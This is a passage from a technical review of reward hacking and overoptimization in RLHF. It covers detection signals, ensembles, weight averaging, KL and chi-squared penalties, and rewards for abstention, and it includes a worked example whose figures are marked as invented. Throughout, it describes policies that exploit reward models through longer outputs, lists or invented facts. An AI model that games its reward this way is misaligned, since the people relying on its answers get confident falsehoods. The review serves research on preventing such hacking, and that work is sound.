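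A rule or an off-the-shelf judge has no comparison data to split, so the equivalent check is to use a second, more accurate grader. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a GPT-4o grader's scores fell while the hacked judge's reward jumped.

### KL divergence and unusual responses

Tracking KL divergence from the starting policy takes little compute, and many training runs already do it. In Anthropic's runs, reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of KL divergence. The researchers hoped regularities like this would help detect unexpected behaviour.

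KL divergence can rise when a policy learns to abstain as well as when it learns to invent facts. In simulations with a gold reward model, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024, *InfoRM*) found that as KL divergence grew, the gold score fell for policies trained with a standard reward model but kept rising for policies trained with their own. *It Takes Two* (2024) reports in a footnote no clear correlation between KL divergence and model quality. A sudden rise is a good reason to run tests that take more work, but it isn't evidence of a particular failure.

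Miao and colleagues look instead at which responses have become unusual. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a vector before scoring it. Training maximizes

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y),$$

where $X$ is the input text, $S$ the vector, $Y$ the human preference and $I$ mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The first term favours vectors that predict the preference, and the second penalizes other information about the text.

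The team asked GPT-4 to mark overoptimized responses, meaning those that were excessively cautious, departed from the user's intent or contained a lot of repetitive, meaningless text. Most of them lay far from the starting policy's responses in the space of these vectors. To track this during training, the researchers group the current policy's responses into clusters $C_i$ and compute the Cluster Separation Index,

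$$\text{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the distance from the cluster's centre to the nearest response from the starting policy. If 1,000 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, the index is 500. If 100 of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 20, it jumps to 2,450. Because the index is a sum, a team has to use the same number of responses at every check.

In a run with a standard reward model, the index rose abruptly between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Computing the index still required InfoRM's vectors, because outliers in standard reward models' internal representations were only weakly related to overoptimization. A team that wants this signal therefore has to train an InfoRM model and run it on test responses throughout the policy's training. The researchers acknowledge that the signal lags somewhat.

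A successor paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), compared several distance measures on responses from a 7-billion-parameter model. Only Mahalanobis distance clearly separated reward-hacked responses from normal ones. It scales distance in each direction by the standard deviation in that direction, so a deviation of 3 units counts as 3 where the standard deviation is 1, but only as 1 where it is 3.

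Neither method is likely to detect an ordinary-looking falsehood. A biography with an invented birthplace looks much like one with the right birthplace, and GPT-4's instructions in the 2024 study didn't list false claims as a sign of overoptimization.

### Answerable and unanswerable questions together

To detect a loss of abstention, a team has to test for it directly, using both answerable and unanswerable questions. A policy that always replies "I don't know" would get a perfect score if all the questions were unanswerable. The test also needs to count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

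*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* shows why unfinished responses must also be counted separately. It tested five reasoning models on 1,000 unanswerable mathematics problems, with a limit of 10,000 tokens per response. The table gives rounded percentages.

| Model | Correct abstention | Hallucinated answer | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18 | 29 | 53 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22 | 23 | 54 |
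| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 35 | 27 | 38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45 | 19 | 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 52 | 17 | 31 |

The distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained more often than the 7-billion-parameter one but also hallucinated more answers, because it finished more of its responses. A team that tracked only abstention would have seen an improvement and missed the increase in hallucinated answers.

These tests need enough labelled questions to distinguish a trend from noise. With 500 questions, an abstention rate near 30% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a single change of 3 points between checkpoints could easily be noise.

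### Calibration and hidden-state probes

A policy may become overconfident before its error rate changes much. Yao and colleagues measured confidence by asking the model each TriviaQA question ten times and taking the share of responses that gave the most common answer. They compared confidence with accuracy to obtain the expected calibration error.

GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both supervised training and reinforcement learning, had a calibration error of 0.120, compared with 0.146 for its base model. The other three reasoning models had higher errors than their non-reasoning counterparts. The difference was 0.042 for DeepMath-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning alone. For the two models that had only supervised training, it was 0.073 (Qwen3-14B) and 0.015 (R1-Distill-Qwen-14B). Calibration can therefore get worse without any reward, but four models are too few to establish a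 pattern for each kind of training.

The measurement requires ten responses and a reference answer for each question, and it does not measure abstention. A policy whose answers agree 40% of the time and are right 40% of the time is perfectly calibrated even though 60% of its answers are false.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. Yao and colleagues trained probes on the activations at the end of a question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They report that probe accuracy fell after reinforcement learning alone or supervised training alone, and conclude that those models had partly lost internal information about their own uncertainty.

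The published figures don't support this conclusion. Nine of the ten probe accuracies are identical to the models' TriviaQA answer accuracies elsewhere in the paper. One probe accuracy is 15.5%, although a two-class classifier can reach at least 50% by always giving the more common label. The table may contain answer accuracies by mistake.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* provides better evidence for probes. It trained linear probes on activations from models' reasoning about 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning progressed, and most exceeded 80% accuracy by the end. If a probe can still identify unanswerable problems while the policy abstains less often, the policy has probably kept the relevant information but stopped acting on it. But the probes may rely partly on simpler clues, such as written remarks about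 missing information or traces of how the problems were altered.

### Checking the reasoning

A team can look for false steps behind correct answers by having a judge or process reward model check each step, or by examining the policy's activations for signs of error. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach with a method called Reasoning Hallucination Detection (RHD).

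RHD converts the activations at several late layers of the network into predictions of the next token and compares them with the final layer's prediction. The reasoning score of step $k$ is

$$R_k = \frac{1}{|c_k|\,|J|} \sum_{t \in c_k} \sum_{j \in J} \text{JSD}\big(q_N(t),\, q_j(t)\big),$$

where $c_k$ is the set of tokens in the step, $J$ the set of late layers, $q_j(t)$ the prediction at layer $j$, and $q_N(t)$ the final one. JSD is Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The researchers interpret a high score as deep reasoning and a low score as shallow pattern-matching. As a test, they added irrelevant phrases to school mathematics problems, and the steps misled by those phrases had lower scores. What the score directly measures is how much the prediction still changes in the late layers, so "depth" remains an interpretation.

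Three patterns were more common in hallucinated reasoning:

- The score fluctuated strongly in the early steps.
- Later steps drew heavily on earlier steps with unusually low or high scores.
- In steps with very high scores, the score tended to rise along with *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable the model finds its own text.

RHD adds measures of these patterns to the average reasoning score, with weights set by regression. The table shows its results on reasoning by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Each figure is an AUC, the chance that the method ranks a random hallucinated response as more suspicious than a random truthful one (guessing would give 0.5).

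| Method | Mathematics | Science | Multi-step factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHD | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o as critic | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Process reward model trained on PRM800K | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Response length | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

RHD did best in two of the three subjects but did worse than GPT-4o on science. On a 14-billion-parameter distilled model, its AUC was between 0.73 and 0.76 in all three. RHD needs the model's activations, so a training team can use it but outside users of a closed model usually can't.

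Even an AUC of 0.80 leads to many false alarms when hallucinations are rare. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 70% of hallucinated responses also flags about 25% of truthful ones. Among 1,000 responses of which 100 are hallucinated, that gives 70 correct flags and 225 false ones. The method is therefore more useful for comparing checkpoints than for rejecting single responses, though the regression weights may become outdated as the policy changes. Sun and colleagues' GRPO-R method also uses the reasoning score as a training reward, so the score is no longer an independent check on models trained this way.

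### Is the test measuring memory?

A rising benchmark score is weak evidence of better reasoning if the problems were in the model's pretraining data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models only the first part of each problem. The table shows how often a model reproduced the rest exactly when given the first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
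|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model correctly answered 53.6% of truncated MATH-500 problems, against 2.4% for Llama. On the newer LiveMathBench, Qwen answered 2% correctly and Llama 1%. These results are strong evidence that the Qwen model had seen many of the MATH-500 problems. The audit takes little compute because it requires no training, but it can miss problems that a model saw in reworded form.

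Memorized answers can make a useless reward look effective. Wu and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and a reward that was randomly 1 or 0, and its MATH-500 accuracy rose noticeably. Much of the gain only restored the accuracy the model already had without the chat format used in training. The researchers attribute the rest to recall, which clipping can reinforce even when rewards are random. With a clipping band of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach an impossible 1.02 before clipping stopped its increase. Clipping therefore limits decreases in that token's probability but not increases, and memorized answers consist largely of such high-probability tokens.

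For a clean test, the researchers generated random arithmetic problems and trained models on those with 5 or 10 steps. A fixed formula gave partial credit for answers close to the correct value $b$:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+10^{-6}},\,1\right),$$

where $a$ is the model's answer. If the correct value is 10, an answer of 10.5 earns about 0.73. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and a reward for wrong answers quickly ruined performance. Arithmetic is a narrower skill than competition mathematics, so these results can't show how much of a particular MATH-500 gain comes from memory. They do show that a team should confirm such gains on new problems.

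Memorization could also distort tests of abstention. Many of the unanswerable problems in these tests are old competition problems with a condition removed. A model that has memorized the original might recall the missing condition, which is a different failure from inventing one. Writing new problems, in answerable and unanswerable versions, would avoid this.

### A worked example

Suppose a team finetunes a policy against a learned reward model and evaluates the policy every 200 steps. The figures below are invented. Reward scores are relative to the starting policy, and every response finishes.

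| Signal | Step 0 | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Held-out reward model | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 6 | 14 | 27 |
| Answerable questions: correct | 40% | 45% | 47% | 47% |
| Answerable questions: wrong | 25% | 27% | 38% | 46% |
| Answerable questions: abstained | 35% | 28% | 15% | 7% |
| Unanswerable questions: abstained | 60% | 57% | 34% | 12% |
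| Calibration error | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Old public mathematics test: correct | 50% | 58% | 64% | 69% |
| New mathematics problems: correct | 30% | 34% | 35% | 34% |

Up to step 200, the policy mostly improves. Its abstention rate on answerable questions falls by 7 percentage points, and most of the additional answers are correct. Between steps 200 and 400, correct answers rise by 2 percentage points and wrong ones by 11. Both reward models' scores are still rising, so the policy may be exploiting an error they share. The held-out model's score doesn't fall until step 600, when the policy is already answering most unanswerable questions. After step 200, the policy keeps improving on the old mathematics test but not on the new problems, which suggests that it is recalling answers to the old test.

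The best checkpoint depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Steps 400 and 600 tie for the highest accuracy. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the starting policy and steps 200, 400 and 600 score 15, 18, 9 and 1 per 100 answerable questions, so step 200 is best. With a penalty of 3 points, they score −35, −36, −67 and −91, so the starting policy is narrowly best.

To find the cause, the team could have both reward models score pairs of responses to the same question, one an abstention and the other a confident false answer. If both models usually score the false answer higher, the reward is training the policy to guess. If both score the abstention higher, the team should check whether the policy has generalized the habit of answering from training questions it usually got right. With a rule-based reward, the team can skip the pairs and check whether the rule rewards abstaining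 more than a wrong answer.

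## What limits overoptimization of a learned reward?

Some methods restrict how far the policy can move from its starting point, and others make the reward model harder to exploit. During optimization, quality rises and then falls. Restricting the policy mainly determines where on this curve training ends. A better reward model can raise the peak or move it further out.

### Early stopping and the KL penalty

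*Early stopping* means keeping the checkpoint where true quality peaks. It can't raise that peak, and it needs some sign of where the peak is, which a reward model trained on held-out comparisons can provide. Lambert's *Over Optimization* reproduces an Anthropic run in which gains on the training reward model stopped carrying over to the held-out one after about 150,000 training samples. That number doesn't transfer to other runs, because the peak depends on the policy, the reward model and the learning rate. If the two reward models share errors, training would stop too late.

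A KL penalty should make the choice of when to stop training matter less, since the policy settles where further gains in reward no longer exceed the added penalty. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the penalty using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence. A larger penalty made the run settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping earlier would have. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

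Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings. PPO's clipping already slows the policy's movement away from its recent versions, and they don't know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. Contrary to their finding, Lambert states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, but he cites no experiment.

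Even if the penalty only acts as early stopping, it is useful when nobody can measure the gold reward during training. The team still has to choose the penalty's strength. Aouad and colleagues tie the KL budget to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but their rule gives no starting value.

### A different divergence

The KL penalty lowers a response's reward in proportion to the logarithm of how much more likely the response has become. With a coefficient of 0.01, making a response 1,000 times as likely reduces its reward by about 0.07 points. A reward model's errors on strange text can easily be larger than that.

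Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalizing the chi-squared divergence instead:

$$\chi^2(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1.$$

Chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself, whereas KL divergence averages its logarithm. A response that has become 10 times as likely contributes 2.3 to the KL average and 10 to the chi-squared average. At 1,000 times as likely, the contributions are 6.9 and 1,000. The chi-squared penalty is therefore far larger for text that the starting policy would almost never write.

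Their argument starts from the correlation $r$ between proxy and true reward on the starting policy's responses. Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on those responses. The proxy then equals $r$ times the true reward plus an error that is uncorrelated with it and has standard deviation $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. When the policy changes, the average error can rise by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$. Subtracting this worst case from the proxy's gain gives

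$$\text{true gain} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The theorem explains why staying close to the starting policy prevents reward hacking, but it guarantees an improvement only for small departures from that policy. Suppose $r = 0.8$, the proxy scores are normally distributed, and the optimization method is best-of-$n$ sampling, for which the chi-squared divergence is $n^2/(2n-1) - 1$. With 4 samples, the proxy gain is 1.03 and the worst-case error is 0.68, so the true reward must rise by at least 0.44 standard deviations. With 16 samples the guaranteed gain falls to 0.19, and with 32 there is no guaranteed gain.

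Reinforcement learning usually moves the policy much further than that. The chi-squared divergence is always at least $e^{D_{\text{KL}}} - 1$, so a KL divergence of 10 nats implies a chi-squared divergence of at least 22,000. At $r = 0.8$, the proxy score would then have to rise by 89 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any gain. Policies may still improve at such distances without this guarantee.

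Laidlaw and colleagues also compared the penalties experimentally, with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table gives the median and standard deviation of the true reward over five training runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| Proxy reward, KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
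| Proxy reward, chi-squared penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

Using a penalty at all mattered far more than which penalty was used. The chi-squared penalty's advantage of 0.13 is smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty. Its wider range of workable coefficients may matter more in practice, because a team without access to the true reward can't search for the best coefficient. The researchers did not train a policy directly on the large reward model for comparison, because they found that a policy could hack that model too with enough optimization.

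When a system acts over many steps, the quantity being penalized can matter more than the choice of divergence. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy can stay close to the original dose at every step and still take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A KL penalty on changes in the distribution of doses gave a true reward of about −73,400, slightly worse than the starting policy's −72,600. A chi-squared penalty on changes in the combinations of patient state and dose that the policy reached gave −47,600. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that answers once, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

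### Combining several reward models

An *ensemble* is a set of reward models that all score the same response. If their errors differ, a response that fools one of them will probably not fool the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$. The first takes the mean. The other two are pessimistic: one takes the lowest score, and the other subtracts a penalty for disagreement,

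$$R = \bar R - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (R_i - \bar R)^2,$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a user asks where an obscure painter was born. One response says that the birthplace isn't known, and the other names an invented town. The scores below are hypothetical and use $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
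|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not known" | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Invented town, one model fooled | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Invented town, all models fooled | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

When only the third model overrates the response with the invented town, the mean still ranks that response above the honest one, because one very high score outweighs two low ones. Both pessimistic rules rank the honest response higher. When all three models overrate the response with the invented town, every rule ranks it higher, and the disagreement penalty is almost zero because the models give it similar scores.

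Taking the lowest score also requires the models to use comparable scales. Training on comparisons doesn't ensure this, because it uses only the difference between the two responses' scores. If one model scored everything 5 points lower than the others, its score would always be the lowest, and the ensemble would behave like that model alone. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small training term that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero.

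Coste and colleagues tested ensembles with the gold-and-proxy design, using a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and a gold model with 7 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

With best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 responses, neither pessimistic rule caused overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. For proxies with 44 million parameters, final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than with a single proxy when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy (the paper's abstract says 70%). These figures compare scores at the end of optimization, when a single proxy's gold score may already have fallen. The advantage would be smaller against a single proxy stopped at its peak.

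With PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization on their own but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty coefficient of 0.01 was enough and caused no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. Ensembles still helped when each proxy reward model was nearly as large as the policy, and ensembles of four or five did noticeably better than ensembles of three.

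Pessimism seems to have worked by discouraging the policy from producing responses that some proxies overrated. In the PPO runs with noisy labels, variance across the proxies grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized their mean, but only by about 20% when the reward included the disagreement penalty.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in "Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking". They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and finetuned each one five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in finetuning.

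The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, but their scores differed on the responses that optimization selected. Two reward models with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time, both for Reddit summaries and for helpful dialogue. Their scores diverged further as reinforcement learning changed the policy.

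Ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining. In a best-of-n test on Reddit summaries with the largest reward models, the summaries these ensembles chose beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it could share the biases of the reward models being tested. When the team used a separate language model, PaLM 2, to judge policies trained with reinforcement learning, they found more reward hacking than the larger reward model had revealed.

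The researchers then looked for specific ways the policies had drifted from the training data. In the helpful-dialogue comparison data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, roughly 50% of responses were. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post. The ensemble didn't prevent these changes because all its members rewarded them.

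Changing the random seed changes how a reward model fits its data, but it doesn't remove biases in the data. If raters slightly prefer longer summaries, every model in an ensemble can learn that preference. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but tend to underestimate it far from the training data, where optimization moves the policy.

Different labels probably explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Coste and colleagues took their labels from the gold model and flipped some at random in the noisy runs, so their design couldn't reveal a bias that the gold model shared with the proxies. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for dialogue and Reddit summaries, and human biases don't cancel out the way random flips do.

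### Averaging the reward models' weights

An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much computation to score each response. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this by averaging the models' parameters instead of their scores:

$$\phi_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ contains all the parameters of reward model $i$. The result is a single reward model that costs no more to run than any of its members. Averaging the parameters of unrelated networks would normally produce a useless one, but it works here because all the members start from the same pretrained model and finetuning doesn't move them far apart. The team varies the order of the data, the learning rate and the starting checkpoint so that the members still differ.

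A simplified model suggests that weight averaging should reduce reward-model overfitting as well as save computation. In this model, a finetuning run learns to use a particular feature of the text with probability $p$. In a large ensemble that averages scores, the feature's influence is proportional to $p$. When the weights are averaged instead, it is proportional to $p^2$, because averaging scales the feature down by $p$ in each of two layers. A feature that one run in five learns therefore keeps 20% of its full influence under score averaging and 4% under weight averaging. Features that only a few runs learn are more likely to be accidents of the data, so reducing their influence should limit overfitting.

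To test this, the team swapped a quarter of the training labels. The weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than the score-averaging ensemble did. It was also more accurate on summaries from new policies, though the difference was at most about a percentage point in the pair of models plotted.

Ramé and colleagues then trained summarization policies with reinforcement learning. A policy trained with a weight-averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model. The same language model labeled the training comparisons and judged the policies, so the test shares the main limitation of the gold-and-proxy design. Averaging ten reward models delayed the decline longer than averaging six but didn't raise the peak, perhaps because the extra four were less accurate.

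The main weakness of weight averaging is that it can't remove a preference for length or confidence that is common in the data. By the same formula, a feature that every run learns has $p = 1$ and keeps its full influence. Weight averaging also requires shared pretraining, which rules out the more diverse ensembles that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues.

### Retraining on the policy's own responses

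Collecting new comparisons addresses shared errors more directly. If the policy has learned to write long lists, the new comparisons will contain long lists, and raters can mark them down. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a policy with 410 million parameters and proxies with 70 or 160 million. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled them, and the team trained a new proxy and then a new policy.

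Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, and gold scores rose. For most versions of the method, the gains diminished after three rounds. Every version still showed some overoptimization after the fourth round, including those that combined the proxies from different rounds.

The largest improvement came from training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far. A proxy trained only on the latest responses may no longer penalize mistakes that the policy has stopped making, which would let the policy return to them. Training on all the comparisons takes more compute. If each round adds the same amount of data, the proxies from four rounds train on ten rounds' worth of data in total instead of four.

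Overoptimization also depends on where each new policy starts. Restarting from the original supervised model was robust because it removed any bad habits from the previous round, but it limited how far optimization could go. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. A corrected reward model can lower the score of a bad habit, but if the policy now produces almost nothing else, training has few better responses to reinforce.

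These experiments use labels that are correct by definition. In practice, the new comparisons help only if raters recognize the exploit. Wang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

### Reducing overfitting in the reward model

A team can also make a single reward model less sensitive to accidents in its data. One option is *label smoothing*, which Ramé and colleagues list among recent proposals. It treats each label as possibly wrong. If $\Delta$ is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, and $\alpha$ is the assumed chance of a wrong label, the loss becomes

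$$-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \alpha\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

A reward model trained with the ordinary loss can always lower that loss on a pair it already ranks as labeled by widening the score gap $\Delta$, even if the label is wrong. Label smoothing with parameter $\alpha$ puts the minimum loss at a finite gap, $\Delta = \log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, which is about 2.2 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1.1 for $\alpha = 0.25$. Training therefore pushes the model less toward memorizing single comparisons or assigning extreme scores.

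Smoothing doesn't help when raters consistently prefer the wrong thing, because it shrinks all gaps in the same way and leaves their direction unchanged.

### Do the results apply to long reasoning?

These language-model experiments used summaries, dialogue or short answers to instructions. Coste and colleagues, for example, limited responses to 256 tokens. Some of the settings can't transfer directly to responses of 10,000 tokens, because a response's KL divergence is summed over its tokens. A KL limit of 10 nats allows an average of 0.1 nats per token in a 100-token summary but only 0.001 in a 10,000-token solution. A limit that suits summaries could therefore prevent a reasoning model from learning much.

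The chi-squared divergence is even harder to use on long text. If the policy changes by an average of just 0.01 nats per token, the KL divergence over 10,000 tokens is 100 nats, and the chi-squared divergence of the whole response is at least $e^{100} - 1$. Training software can't reliably estimate such a large value from samples, so a team would probably need a per-token version, which the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover.

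Pessimism is easier to adapt. Cheng and colleagues applied a related idea across the steps of one response, instead of across several reward models, by using the lowest step score. This delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. DeepSeek's brief use of learned rewards at the end of R1's training was a form of early stopping.

### Which methods were tested for hallucination?

The studies above tested early stopping, the KL and chi-squared penalties, weight averaging, retraining, and Coste and colleagues' ensembles by measuring gold reward or a judge's preference, not hallucination.

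Eisenstein and colleagues came closest to testing hallucination. In their third task, the policy summarized news articles, and the reward model estimated whether the article supported the summary. Ensembles brought only small improvements, and different pretraining made little difference. The policies learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers. The reward models were arguably right to rate these summaries as safer, since they made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the reward didn't measure how informative a summary was, and adding more reward models with the same objective wouldn't change that.

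A disagreement penalty might still discourage invented facts if the reward models scored unfamiliar claims differently. But if Kang and colleagues are right about default scores, ensemble members trained on the same labels should learn similar defaults, so they could all give the same unfamiliar claim a high score. The conservative reward model lowers the default directly, and Kang and colleagues measured its effect on false facts.

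## What reduces hallucination during reinforcement finetuning?

Ordinary answer matching gives "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer, and it ignores false statements that don't change the answer. Researchers have tried adding problems where abstaining is correct, changing the reward for abstaining or for stated confidence, and checking the facts in a response. These methods differ in the resources they require and in how often they make a model withhold an answer it would have got right.

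### Adding unanswerable problems

Shi and colleagues replaced a tenth of their training problems with unanswerable ones, which o3-mini made in the same way as the altered problems in their test. It could delete a necessary condition, make a condition vague or impossible, ask about something the problem never mentions, or remove the question. It could also decline to alter a problem. A fixed rule gave a reward of 1 for correctly answering an answerable problem or abstaining on an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else.

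The table compares ordinary training with training on the mixture, in percentages.

| Model | Abstention, altered problems | Abstention, SelfAware | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 73 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 → 90 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 → 75 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 1 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |

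AMC23 has only 40 problems, so a loss of 8 percentage points is about three problems. On the larger mathematics tests, accuracy fell by at most 5 points. The method adds almost no compute to training, which took about 150 GPU-hours for a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model with any mixture.

The right proportion of unanswerable problems depends on how well the policy can recognize them. Let $u$ be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, as far as the policy can tell, and $p$ its chance of being right if the problem has an answer. Abstaining earns $u$ on average and answering earns $(1-u)p$, so abstaining pays better when

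$$p < \frac{u}{1-u}.$$

If a policy can't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, $u$ is the proportion of unanswerable problems in the training data. When 1% of problems are unanswerable, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering only if $p$ is below about 1%. The cutoff rises to 11% when 10% are unanswerable and to 43% when 30% are. At 50%, the expected reward for abstaining is always at least as high as for answering.

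Training on a mixture with 1% unanswerable problems changed little. With 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%. Accuracy presumably fell no further because the models could recognize many of the unanswerable problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly learned to abstain when 10% of the problems were unanswerable, but with 30% it abstained about 90% of the time and kept its accuracy on answerable problems. A model of that size can therefore learn to abstain.

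Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample and found that about 13% of o3-mini's alterations had failed to produce a valid unanswerable problem. If such a problem still has an answer, the rule mistakenly rewards the model for abstaining. At the 10% mixture, this could affect about 1.3% of all training problems.

More seriously, the study didn't measure needless abstention on factual questions. All 1,032 of its SelfAware questions were unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would score 100%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 99% could mean that it recognizes unanswerable questions, or that it has become reluctant to answer factual questions in general. For the answerable mathematics problems, the study reports only accuracy, which doesn't separate needless abstentions from wrong answers.

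### Making abstention worth more than an error

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed the reward but not the questions. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the policy is more than 50% likely to be right. A judge decided which answers were correct. For comparison, the team trained other policies with a two-valued reward that gave −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers.

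In GRPO, the advantage of an abstention depends on the other responses in the group. For example, four responses to the question about the treaty might include one right answer, two wrong answers and one "I don't know". The three-valued rewards are then 1, −1, −1 and 0, and the advantages are about 1.51, −0.90, −0.90 and 0.30. Under answer matching, the abstention had an advantage of −0.58. With the three-valued reward, an abstention has a positive advantage whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. Training therefore encourages abstention on questions the policy usually gets wrong and discourages it on questions the policy usually gets right.

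The team trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives average percentages before training, after training with the two-valued reward, and after training with the three-valued one. The remaining responses were abstentions.

| Model | Retrieved documents | Correct: before / two-valued / three-valued | Wrong: before / two-valued / three-valued |
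|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 32.1 / 36.7 / 31.0 | 53.1 / 63.3 / 20.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 37.7 / 52.2 / 44.4 | 54.1 / 47.7 / 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 22.7 / 28.6 / 18.6 | 61.4 / 70.6 / 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 38.6 / 47.9 / 37.6 | 46.5 / 50.1 / 14.6 |

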